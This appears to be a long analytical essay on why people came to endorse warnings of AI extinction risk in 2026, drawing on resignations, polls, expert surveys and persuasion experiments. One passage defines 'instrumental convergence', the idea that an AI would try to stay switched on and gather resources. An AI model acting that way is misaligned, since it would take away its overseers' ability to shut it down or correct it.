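The timing suggests that new evidence was not the whole explanation for the public's reaction. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in seven weeks before Coxon resigned, but the disclosure received a small fraction of the coverage he did. Coxon told the public little about AI that it could not have learned in July. However, on 8 September, the day he resigned, OpenAI also published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and Rogan's interview with Kokotajlo came out. The effects of these three events cannot be separated by timing alone.

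Earlier resignations are more informative. Hinton left Google in 2023. Kokotajlo, Leike and William Saunders left OpenAI in 2024, and Saunders explained his reasons to a Senate committee. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a letter warning that the world was in peril. All were insiders who gave much the same warning, and Hinton was far more eminent than Coxon, but none of them reached nearly as many people as Coxon did. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compared them to people striking matches on damp ground, which the events of 2026 had since dried out. Granovetter's threshold model allows for both new evidence and a small trigger.

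The order in which people spoke up fits a preference cascade best inside the labs. More than a thousand employees had signed the July letter, so by September each of them knew that many colleagues were uneasy. Hubinger and others then agreed with Coxon almost at once, too quickly for seven posts to have convinced them. Kuran's theory also requires that people had been keeping their views to themselves. Mowshowitz reported that companies discouraged current staff from discussing extinction, so when Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit, released interviews with lab employees on the subject, most of those willing to talk had already left.

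The opinion had been fairly easy to find, though. Hubinger had been publishing on the danger since at least 2019, Amodei had put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25%, and Noahpinion cited a large survey in which many AI researchers saw a real chance of extinction. A reader of LessWrong would have learned nothing from Coxon about what people in the labs believed. Only people who did not follow the subject were unaware of it, and they weren't hiding a view of their own.

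Kuran also observes that after a regime falls, many people who had been content with it claim that they always hated it. An employee who says in October that he has been frightened for years may be remembering correctly or adjusting his past to suit the new mood, so statements from before September, such as Hubinger's papers, are much better evidence.

The theory fits Congress poorly. On the Tuesday after the resignation, Soares had arranged to meet one representative in Washington, and about six members came to ask him how much time was left and what they should do. They seemed to him to be asking for the first time. People who had secretly held the view would not have needed to ask. Casar may fit the theory, since he believed the argument before he called AI an emergency, but nobody has shown that fear kept him quiet in between.

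Media contagion best explains what happened among the general public. Views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold, to a record. Soares sold more books that Wednesday than he usually sold in a week. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade, got a message from a former girlfriend telling him that this was exactly what he had been saying for years. She had heard the argument before, apparently without acting on it, and wrote when it was on the news. Polls taken before September had already found that many Americans worried about AI, but few ranked it high among their concerns, and no one was punishing them for telling pollsters so.

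People can still think for themselves when concern spreads by contagion. Someone who buys a book after seeing a frightening clip is trying to check the clip's claims. The contagion account predicts that interest will fade, and three months later it hadn't faded entirely, though new resignations, hearings and bills kept giving reporters something to cover. So Mowshowitz's description is roughly right for lab employees, a group of some tens of thousands. Their agreement became news, and the coverage spread concern to the general public.

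### The charge of a funded campaign

Users of X on the political right soon asked whether someone had organised all this. In *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, DataRepublican describes tracing the funding of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and of similar groups, and repeatedly finding effective altruists. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleged "a premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown. As evidence, the student paper cited links between effective altruism and two nonprofits that had helped organise the July letter. One of the leaders of Guidelight AI Standards had been active on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015, and two of Encode AI's funders were close to the movement. The paper also cited donations from Anthropic to Ted Lieu, who introduced a bill for an AI "kill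 switch" two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

Some of these connections are weaker evidence than the paper suggested. The nonprofits' role was public the day the letter appeared, because Reuters named both. Lieu had signed the extinction statement in May 2023, so his concern predated the donations of 2025 and 2026. Coxon said he had consulted other people who had left AI companies but had made the decision himself, and that nobody could manufacture such a response. Lambert, who thinks the chance of extinction is too small to discuss, also rejected the idea of a conspiracy. Coxon had arranged for the Wall Street Journal to have the story first, and Lambert suspected he had also asked advocacy groups to spread it. Lambert called this "opportunistic media coordination" and thought the politicians who followed were mostly taking up an issue that was already gaining attention.

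The connections do weaken the evidence in another way, one that doesn't depend on money. Hubinger used to work at MIRI, where Soares is president. Coxon spent his formative years among rationalists in London, according to Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'*. A legislator who hears the same warning from Coxon, Hubinger, Soares and Kokotajlo should not treat it as four separate discoveries, because they have been reading one another, or the same few writers, for years.

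A related accusation is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. Axios reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, used the phrase for Amodei's November proposals. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that he has also called the groups that want stricter AI rules a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Mowshowitz answered that companies trying to spread fear for profit would not discourage their employees from talking about it, or lose the most worried ones. Coxon had also left Anthropic two months before he would have received any of its shares, though he still had a stake in OpenAI. This is a good reply to the claim that the labs arranged the warnings, but it doesn't show that the rules Amodei proposed would hurt Anthropic, and a sincere executive may well find that the safest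 policy is also good for business.

Tyler Johnston, the founder of a group that monitors AI companies, concluded in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) that the accusation "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". He used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tying AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became more common immediately after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had links to the White House, to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or to political groups with industry money, including Leading the Future.

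He conceded that many well-funded groups were promoting the warnings too, and that some of the loudest critics had no known ties to the industry. Because he searched for accounts that pushed one story, his method shows who posted most but not how typical they were of people who doubt AI risk. The start-up executives Byrnes met had formed their doubts by using AI. Someone who began repeating the word "doomer" on 10 September because the accounts he admires were using it was following fashion, just as much as anyone who shared Coxon's thread for the same reason.

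Mowshowitz thought the attacks on effective altruism were meant to turn AI risk into a partisan issue, so that Republicans would reject it because of who believed it. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and a White House memo accused the movement of preferring to save "shrimp over families", a reference to its interest in animal welfare. If the attacks succeed, a Republican who had worked through the argument would have a reason to keep quiet, and the United States would have the kind of hidden opinion that Kuran described.

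### Sincere but wrong

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists who expect AI to change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They thought both sides of this quarrel had overlooked the possibility that the people giving the warnings were sincere but mistaken. They doubted that anyone had coordinated the response to Coxon. In their view, AI mostly worsens existing dangers, which governments badly neglect. An international panel estimated in 2019 that most countries could prepare for a pandemic for a dollar or two per person each year. Governments mostly ignored such advice, and even after COVID they funded only part of what was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor also take seriously the chance that cyberattacks will bring down most of the internet for a long time.

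They see the autumn as an example of what goes wrong. The summer's break-ins were real and had lessons for computer security, but the public barely noticed them. A prediction of extinction got the attention because it is far more gripping. They worry that louder warnings of this kind will not lead to better policy.

Lambert argued that the warnings could be wrong because they relied heavily on AI improving itself, a process he expects to be "lossy". Models have become superhuman at mathematics and programming but remain weak in other kinds of reasoning, and people still have to decide how a lab uses its computers. Speeding up some research tasks would therefore expose the next bottleneck rather than cause an intelligence explosion. He added that lab researchers had repeatedly been right about AI's progress, which made them credible but did not guarantee that their next forecast would be right.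 Living among colleagues who all expect the same thing might also distort their judgment.

The claim that extinction crowds out better-grounded risks is harder to support from these months. Customers of the security company Quest Software, who had assumed they would not be hacked, began preparing for it, and a Quest vice president credited both the break-in and the Anthropic employees' posts. A maker of compliance software for medical device companies decided to review all its risk-management systems. By October every senator at the hearing seemed to know the details of the Hugging Face incident. Coxon had mentioned it in his thread, and he probably did more to publicise it than the disclosure did. Pandemic risk did not benefit in the same way, however. Congress also has limited time, so a legislator who spends the session on a superintelligence ban may have none left for protecting hospitals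 from ransomware.

### Effective altruism and the labs

Sacks accused effective altruists of trying to hold the AI industry back. People who want to stop the industry made the opposite complaint. Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that humanists should take over the cause. The essay appeared on the day Anthropic's shares went on sale.

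The ties are clear. Holden Karnofsky, who in 2012 told donors not to support the Singularity Institute, now works at Anthropic. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* reports that he once shared a home with Dario Amodei and is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president. Dario Amodei says he is not part of the movement. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, goes further than Connor Williams and names individuals. She told Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was a sellout for joining Anthropic, because she thinks nobody can be serious about safety and work there.

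People who join a lab usually justify it by saying that somebody will build the technology and that careful people should be involved. The events of September give some support to both this argument and its critics. Hubinger's reply to Coxon carried weight because he worked at Anthropic, and an outsider with the same opinion would have made no news. But he stayed in his job after saying that the company had no plan for the problem, and Coxon thought that such justifications for working at a lab kept the race going.

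Whoever is right, the dilution argument does not describe this dispute well. According to that argument, newcomers damage a movement's reputation, but Karnofsky and Carlsmith had been thinking about AI risk long before it was popular. Some outsiders also had doubts about the early supporters. Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, had known little about AI before the autumn and set out to learn who was worried. He found rationalism and effective altruism, at least in their popular versions, full of absurd ideas. He hesitated because so many of the people predicting doom came from those circles, not because of the parents and pop singers. He also warned his readers that finding the rationalists and effective altruists absurd was no reason to think AI was fine.

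## What polls, expert surveys and experiments show about why people agree

The senators, singers and lab employees who spoke about AI risk in the autumn of 2026 did so where colleagues, voters and fans could hear them. People who answer a poll speak only to the pollster, so Bianca the podcaster would gain no standing by ticking a box about extinction. Polls are therefore a better guide than signatures to what people privately think, but they reveal little about why people think it. Pollsters seldom ask for reasons, and someone who has never considered the question can still choose an answer, perhaps the one that matches last night's news.

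### The headline figures

Monmouth University asked Americans in 2015 whether they worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, but such polls became common only in the spring of 2023. The Star's *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll two weeks before the extinction statement appeared. That July, YouGov asked voters about the statement itself for the AI Policy Institute, which published the result in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. The institute says openly that it wants polls it can use to press lawmakers to act. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presented a survey for The Argument, an online magazine. Two more polls followed Coxon's resignation, one from Politico, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk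 AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and one from Quinnipiac University, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Poll | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters and Ipsos, May 2023 | Americans | Whether AI could threaten civilisation | 61% thought it could |
| YouGov, July 2023 | 1,001 voters | Whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 70% agreed |
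| The Argument, May to June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% thought it likely |
| Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% saw at least a moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% were very or somewhat concerned |

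A Yahoo and YouGov poll from October 2025 produced another much-quoted figure, 53%. Lined up, the four best-known figures, 70%, 53%, 63% and 73%, seem to show public concern falling while governments lost interest and recovering when Coxon resigned.

The questions are too different to support that story. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can consistently agree that preventing it should be a global priority, feel somewhat concerned about it, call the risk small and deny that it is likely. The headline result also depends on which answers a journalist adds together. In Politico's poll, 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. The majority in the headlines combines the first three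 groups, since the first two make up only 37%.

Results vary even when the wording stays the same. Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, surveyed 2,407 American adults about the extinction statement in June 2023 and estimated that 59% of the population agreed with it. That was 11 points lower than YouGov found among voters a month later. Rethink let people stay neutral, and about 12% did. When the UK government tested the same statement abroad, agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea.

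Poll results can depend more on the form of the answers than on the wording of the question. In April 2023 Rethink offered a scale of verbal answers, and an estimated 66% of Americans thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June it asked for a percentage instead. Only 13% gave zero, and half the population put the chance at 15% or more. Worry about AI had barely changed between the two polls, with the share who worried a little at most going from 71% to 68%. The most common answer in June was about 1%, and someone who gives that answer might well call extinction "not at all likely". A minority who gave very high numbers pulled the average up to 26%.

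New wording doesn't always change the result, but pollsters have to test it to find out. YouGov worried that one of its questions assumed AI could end humanity, and that earlier questions in the survey had put people in a gloomy mood. When it fixed both problems in a second poll, the result was almost the same, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned.

Answers to policy questions shift the most with how the question is posed, because people compare a proposal with the alternatives offered. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June 2026 poll that gave 1,007 likely voters a series of forced choices. They preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. A campaigner could cite accurate figures from this poll to claim that voters favor a ban, or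 reject it, by more than three to one.

Even the effect of age varies between polls. In the institute's survey, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. Four months later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), people under 30 expressed more concern than people over 60. Young people may have become more concerned between the two surveys, but the results may also differ because the institute recruited its sample from opt-in online panels and the surveys asked different questions.

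### Asking the same question again

To measure change in opinion, a pollster has to repeat a question word for word to a comparable sample. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey that put the same core questions to about 1,300 adults in late winter and again in early summer. A third round would measure any change through the autumn.

Quinnipiac has asked one relevant question three times, though it concerns daily life and not extinction. In April 2025, about 44% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the figure had risen to 55% by March 2026. In late September, after the break-in at Hugging Face and two weeks of headlines about Coxon, it was 53%. Americans had turned against AI before either event, and the warnings of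 extinction did not make them more pessimistic about daily life. Quinnipiac University (2026) found a similar shift on education, where the share expecting more harm than good rose from 54% to 64% in the year to March.

Some of the concern about extinction may therefore reflect a general dislike of AI. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* interpreted the Politico poll as a sign of deep negative feeling about the technology. Someone who is angry about data centres and afraid for her job may pick the most pessimistic answer without having a view about superintelligence.

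Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people related to it. His fear comes from a 1984 film and a realistic guess about his own industry, rather than from reasoning through the argument for AI risk or following a fashion of 2026.

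People who worry about AI have different dangers in mind. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so by themselves. Someone in the first group may fear an engineered plague or a flood of scams.

### Worried, but about other things first

The salience of AI, or how highly people rank it against other issues, is different from how worried they say they are when a pollster raises it. Gallup asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country without suggesting any answers, and about half a percent have named AI or technology. The Democratic pollster David Shor ranked 39 issues by their importance to voters, and AI came 22nd. AI Impacts, a research group, reviewed American polls and found that AI was the top political issue for fewer than 1% of people. AI usually ranks low even among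 catastrophes. In YouGov's poll, it came fifth of nine possible causes of human extinction. Extinction came last in Seismic's list of worries about AI itself.

Among registered voters in Jain's poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Only about 2% did both, since 25% expected extinction but didn't name AI. That is roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else. These fractions are rough because the percentages are rounded, but expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to whether voters wanted politicians to prioritize AI.

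They may not really believe it and may only be repeating a phrase, which would explain why the belief changes nothing else about them. They may also be fatalists. Theusch thought there was nothing he could do to control AI, and someone who thinks that may see no point in ranking it. Others may expect extinction to be a century away, or assume that they have to pay the rent either way, just as plenty of people who think nuclear war is quite possible vote on the price of food.

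The headline figures vary so much because the issue has low salience. People who have thought hard about a question tend to give the same answer however a pollster phrases it. If most respondents work out their answer on the spot, small hints in the wording will affect it a lot, and the last confident person they heard may too.

### Who might be leading the public

The heads of the AI companies were among the most prominent people to give the warning, but Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in them. In the Politico poll, though, about half thought that leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they said, and 26% thought they were marketing their products. People can distrust a company and still believe it when it admits something against its own interest, as they would if a car maker they distrusted admitted that its brakes may fail. Owen the pharmacist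 defers to researchers he thinks competent and honest, whereas much of the public seems to be taking a confession at face value.

Party loyalty is the other likely influence. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reported that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did, while the overall figure stayed at 46%. Confidence fell among Democrats and rose among Republicans after a Republican president who favours the industry took office. If Americans had been responding mainly to what AI could do, confidence should have moved in the same direction in both parties.

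That looks like people taking their opinion from their party. But a Democrat could defend the change by pointing out that whether AI serves the public depends partly on who regulates it, and that she trusts this government less than the last. The swap was also in confidence in AI, not in beliefs about the chance of extinction, and majorities of both parties still wanted strict regulation (62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans).

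### Do people who know more worry more?

Specialists understand the argument for AI risk best, so they should be more persuaded than the public if the argument is good and less persuaded if the concern is a fashion.

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. The 2022 median was also 5%. The 2023 survey, with 2,778 respondents, included a question about the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was again 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. The median view was therefore much the same before ChatGPT and the open letters as it was after them. If a fashion had swept through the field in 2023, the median should have changed. However, all three surveys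 predate the models that alarmed lab employees in 2026, and only about 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 replied.

The public gave higher odds than AI researchers did, even though the researchers were asked a broader question, which included a permanent loss of power and set no deadline. In Rethink's June 2023 poll, the median American answer was 15%. Ordinary people are not used to expressing small risks as percentages, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, the comparison is some evidence against the view that concern simply rises with expertise in AI.

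For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about concepts and objections from debates on AI safety. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the step in the argument that says an AI would try to stay switched on and gather resources. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

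Field took this to mean that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. That may be right, but self-selection could produce the same pattern. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers are inclined to worry about AI from the start, and half of them read up on the subject, while only one in ten of the other 80 does. Then 10 of the 18 who read up were already inclined to worry, compared with 10 of the 82 who didn't.

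| | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar with the argument | 10 | 8 | 56% |
| Unfamiliar with it | 10 | 72 | 12% |

In this example, researchers familiar with the term "instrumental convergence" are more than four times as likely to be worried about AI risk as those who aren't, yet nobody changed their mind by reading. People also mostly learn the term from others who are already worried. Similarly, a survey would find that people who know what a trine is believe in astrology more than people who don't.

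A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, suggests that informed people don't necessarily end up concerned. It brought specialists together with superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. They argued for months and could earn money for persuasive reasoning. At the end, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

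*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute's next study, with a smaller group, describes eight weeks of discussion among 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Each group had heard the other's case for eight weeks, so ignorance of it can't explain a gap that large. The groups were much closer on the chance of a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the worried group at 40%. They disagreed mostly about how fast AI would change the world.

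Two opposite explanations fit this stubbornness. Both groups may have been reasoning from different expectations about technology, which no argument could settle in two months. Or each group may have held its view out of loyalty to the friends and colleagues who shared it. The organisers chose the participants because they disagreed, so each explanation is more likely here than it would be among randomly chosen experts.

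### An evening at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a public lecture on 11 March 2026 to test whether arguments change minds. Soares spent about 13 minutes summarising the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, such as that models trained on human writing might understand human values better than older kinds of AI would. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Before and after the event, people used their phones to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction or a permanent loss of human power if companies went on largely unimpeded.

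People who came to hear a speaker argue that AI would kill everyone were already worried before the talk. Their median estimate of the risk was between 40% and 60%, and 93% agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. After the talk, the median estimate was between 60% and 80%. Most people (61%) did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

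| How much people had heard before | Number | Gave a higher answer | Gave a lower answer | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

About 180 people attended, but only 89 answered both surveys. Another 40 answered only the first, and some of them may have left because they were unimpressed. Their absence probably doesn't explain the overall result. For as many people to have become less worried as more worried, 23 of those 40 would have had to become less worried, and hardly anyone who answered both surveys did.

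A bigger weakness is the lack of a comparison group. Nobody knows how the same people would have answered after an hour with an equally good speaker on the other side, or after reading the argument at home without knowing who wrote it. The listeners heard reasons, but they heard them from a bestselling author on a Harvard stage, in a room where most people agreed. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some may have felt pressure to give a higher number. They also took part in the event they studied, one as the speaker and the other as the host.

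The pattern across the four groups doesn't show whether people were weighing arguments or deferring to Soares, because newcomers should move most in either case. They would be weighing arguments that were new to them, or deferring because they had the least knowledge of their own to set against his. Newcomers' confidence in their answers rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. An hour is long enough to learn the outline of the case and one or two objections, but probably not to justify that much extra certainty.

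In the same survey, people who had read a great deal about AI risk gave about the same odds before the talk as people who had read a little, but lower odds than them afterwards. This is the opposite of the pattern Field found. Everyone in the room had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, so the survey missed uninterested people, who make up most of the unworried and uninformed people in a wider survey.

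### Reasons given on a podcast

Researchers can also study people's reasons by collecting the ones they give. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) draws on nearly 500 episodes of Lex Fridman's long-form interview podcast, released between 2018 and 2026. The researchers used several language models to break each guest's opinions about AI into premises. A premise could state a present fact, a forecast, a cause, a definition or a value. When a guest left out a step, the models supplied it, assuming the guest was being coherent.

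The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy told Lex Fridman that nobody could guarantee control of a superintelligence for ever, partly because no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs and a species gets no second chance after extinction. Yann LeCun thought the danger was overstated because he expected AI to improve gradually and personal AI assistants to block hostile ones, much as spam filters block junk mail. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

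Koçak and colleagues compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one, 9,182 pairs in all. They looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the two speakers settled everything else.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
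| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Guests disagreed mostly about how AI works and what will happen next, as the Forecasting Research Institute's participants had, and seldom about what AI can do now or what would be good for humanity. In particular, they split over whether an AI is an artefact whose behaviour its designers can foresee or a process that can go beyond what they foresee. Field's experts had divided similarly, into those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent, and Karnofsky had made nearly the same distinction in 2012.

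Such detailed disagreement is some evidence of reasoning, but people can also pick up a way of seeing AI from others, along with the arguments for it. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed news articles and social media and interviewed AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. Even the professionals relied on ready-made pictures of AI, such as a tool or a humanlike mind, to keep up with the news and explain their work to friends and family.

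The podcast study can't detect whether a guest endorses AI risk because it is fashionable. Fridman asks his guests to explain themselves for hours, so all of them give reasons, and none says he believes in AI risk because his friends do. About three-quarters of the conclusions had at least one unstated premise, which the models filled in, so a guest reciting a half-remembered argument would have looked as logical as Ruth the actuary. Koçak and colleagues say they studied expressed reasoning, which may differ from whatever produced the opinion.

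Their catalogue does help answer Hanson's question of whether people who believe in AI risk do so for the same reasons. The pessimists' 106 conclusions relied on 32 different causal stories. The most common, in which a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that have no place for humans, appeared in only 14 chains of reasoning from 12 speakers. The guests should have sounded more alike if they had all been copying one source. But a movement whose members give 32 explanations also lacks the common argument that Hanson thought it needed. The optimists were no more united, with 38 stories. The models may have counted some variations on one idea as separate stories.

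### Separating the argument from the person who makes it

Only an experiment can properly separate the effect of an argument from the effect of whoever endorses it. A researcher could randomly assign people to four groups. One would read the argument for AI risk with no name attached, another would learn only that a famous person accepts it, a third would get both, and the last neither. Giving some readers a bad argument instead would show whether they were weighing the argument at all, because people who do so should be less persuaded by a bad one.

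Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports randomised experiments in which 10,800 people saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of present harms or as a benefit. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, and no less concerned about present harms. So media coverage can create some concern by itself, as the idea of media contagion requires. The experiments couldn't compare the effects of arguments and endorsements, because a headline is neither a full argument nor an endorsement from a particular person.

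Research on other subjects comes closer to showing why people agree. In a 1981 experiment, Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman told students that their university might introduce a difficult final exam, either the next year or in ten years. The students then heard strong or weak arguments for the exam, attributed to either an expert commission or a high-school class. Those who might have to take the exam paid attention to the quality of the arguments, while those who would have graduated before it started were swayed mostly by who made them.

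If extinction from AI feels as remote to most voters as an exam ten years away, they too should respond more to the speaker than to the argument. That would fit the low salience of AI and how little Coxon told the public about AI that was new. It would also mean that the same person could follow others at first and begin to reason once the danger seemed close. One experiment about a student exam is limited evidence, but it gives a reason to expect lab employees, whose work is at stake, to judge the arguments more carefully than people who see a clip on their phones.

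People are also bad at noticing when they follow others. Geoffrey Cohen, in *Party over Policy* (2003), showed students a proposed welfare programme and told them which party supported it. Liberal students backed a harsh programme if they thought Democrats did, and conservative students backed a generous one if they thought Republicans did. Both groups believed they had judged the policy on its details. A senator or podcast guest who sincerely says the argument for AI risk persuaded him may be making the same mistake, and so may a sceptic who says he rejected it because he found its flaws.

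In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested 4,531 Americans on 24 political issues. Some read arguments and evidence for a position, some learned that Donald Trump or Joe Biden opposed it, and some got both. The leader's opinion often moved his supporters more than the arguments did, but the arguments worked just as well on people who knew their own leader disagreed. People seemed to treat the arguments and the leader's opinion as separate pieces of information.

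Trump had played down fears of AI, but most of his voters had not adopted his view. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 60% of people who voted for him in 2024 said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters. The poll can't show how much of that ten-point gap was due to Trump's influence.

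## How to tell a reasoned endorsement from a fashionable one

People who follow their party or their friends often believe they judged the question for themselves, as the students in Cohen's experiment did. Asking a signer about her motives is therefore little help in telling whether she reasoned her way to the position. An outsider has to judge from what she said and did, and from how much her decision depended on other people's.

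### What one more name is worth

Ruth, the actuary who studied the argument, is three times as likely to sign a letter if AI risk is real as if it isn't. The signature of Bianca, the podcaster, is only slight evidence. If the risk is real, somewhat more researchers will be worried about it, and so will somewhat more of the guests she copies. If she signs with probability 0.5 when the risk is real and 0.45 when it isn't, the ratio is about 1.1.

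A legislator who can't tell the two apart has to average over everyone who might have signed. With the new figure for Bianca, the signature of a random member of the group is worth this much:

| Share of the group like Ruth | Signs if the risk is real | Signs if it isn't | Ratio | A legislator who starts at 10% moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 25% |
| 80% | 0.58 | 0.25 | 2.3 | 20% |
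| 10% | 0.51 | 0.425 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.1 | 11% |

A signature from the mostly fashionable group multiplies her odds by only 1.2, but ten such signatures would multiply them by about 6.2 (1.2¹⁰), twice as much as Ruth's alone. A long list would be strong evidence even if most signers were careless, provided they had all decided separately.

### A thousand signatures with the evidence of two

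*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) analyzes what happens when people decide one after another and can see what the others did but not why.

Suppose a thousand researchers decide in turn whether to sign a letter about AI risk. At first, they all think the risk is as likely to be real as not. Each has privately looked at some evidence, which points the right way 70% of the time. The first researcher's evidence suggests the risk is real, so she signs. The second signs too if his evidence agrees with hers. If it doesn't, the two pieces cancel out, and he follows his own and doesn't sign.

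Now suppose the first two researchers have both signed. The third researcher's evidence may point the other way, but that is one piece against two, so she signs anyway. The fourth knows that she would have signed whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her signature. He has the same two informative signatures to go on as she did, so he signs too, and so does everyone after him, in what is called an information cascade.

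The first two researchers are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If they disagree, the third starts afresh. So when copying begins, the copied position is wrong about 16% of the time (0.09 ÷ 0.58). In the 1992 paper, an undecided person tosses a coin instead of following his own evidence, which makes the second signature less informative, and the crowd ends up wrong about 25% of the time.

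If the thousand researchers had pooled their evidence, the majority would almost certainly have been right. They did not, so their letter should multiply the legislator's odds by (0.7 ÷ 0.3)², or about 5.4, the same as when it had two signatures.

These researchers copy because it makes them more accurate, not because they are vain or lazy. Someone who copies is right 84% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who relies on her own evidence. But her copying is useless to everyone who comes later. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of three decades of research, cites a real case in which transplant patients turned down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so.

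The same process can produce a crowd of sceptics. If the first two researchers decline to sign, all the others decline too, regardless of their own private evidence. Before 2014, Karnofsky took the silence of AI researchers as a sign that they had a good answer to the argument, but they may have been silent only because their colleagues were.

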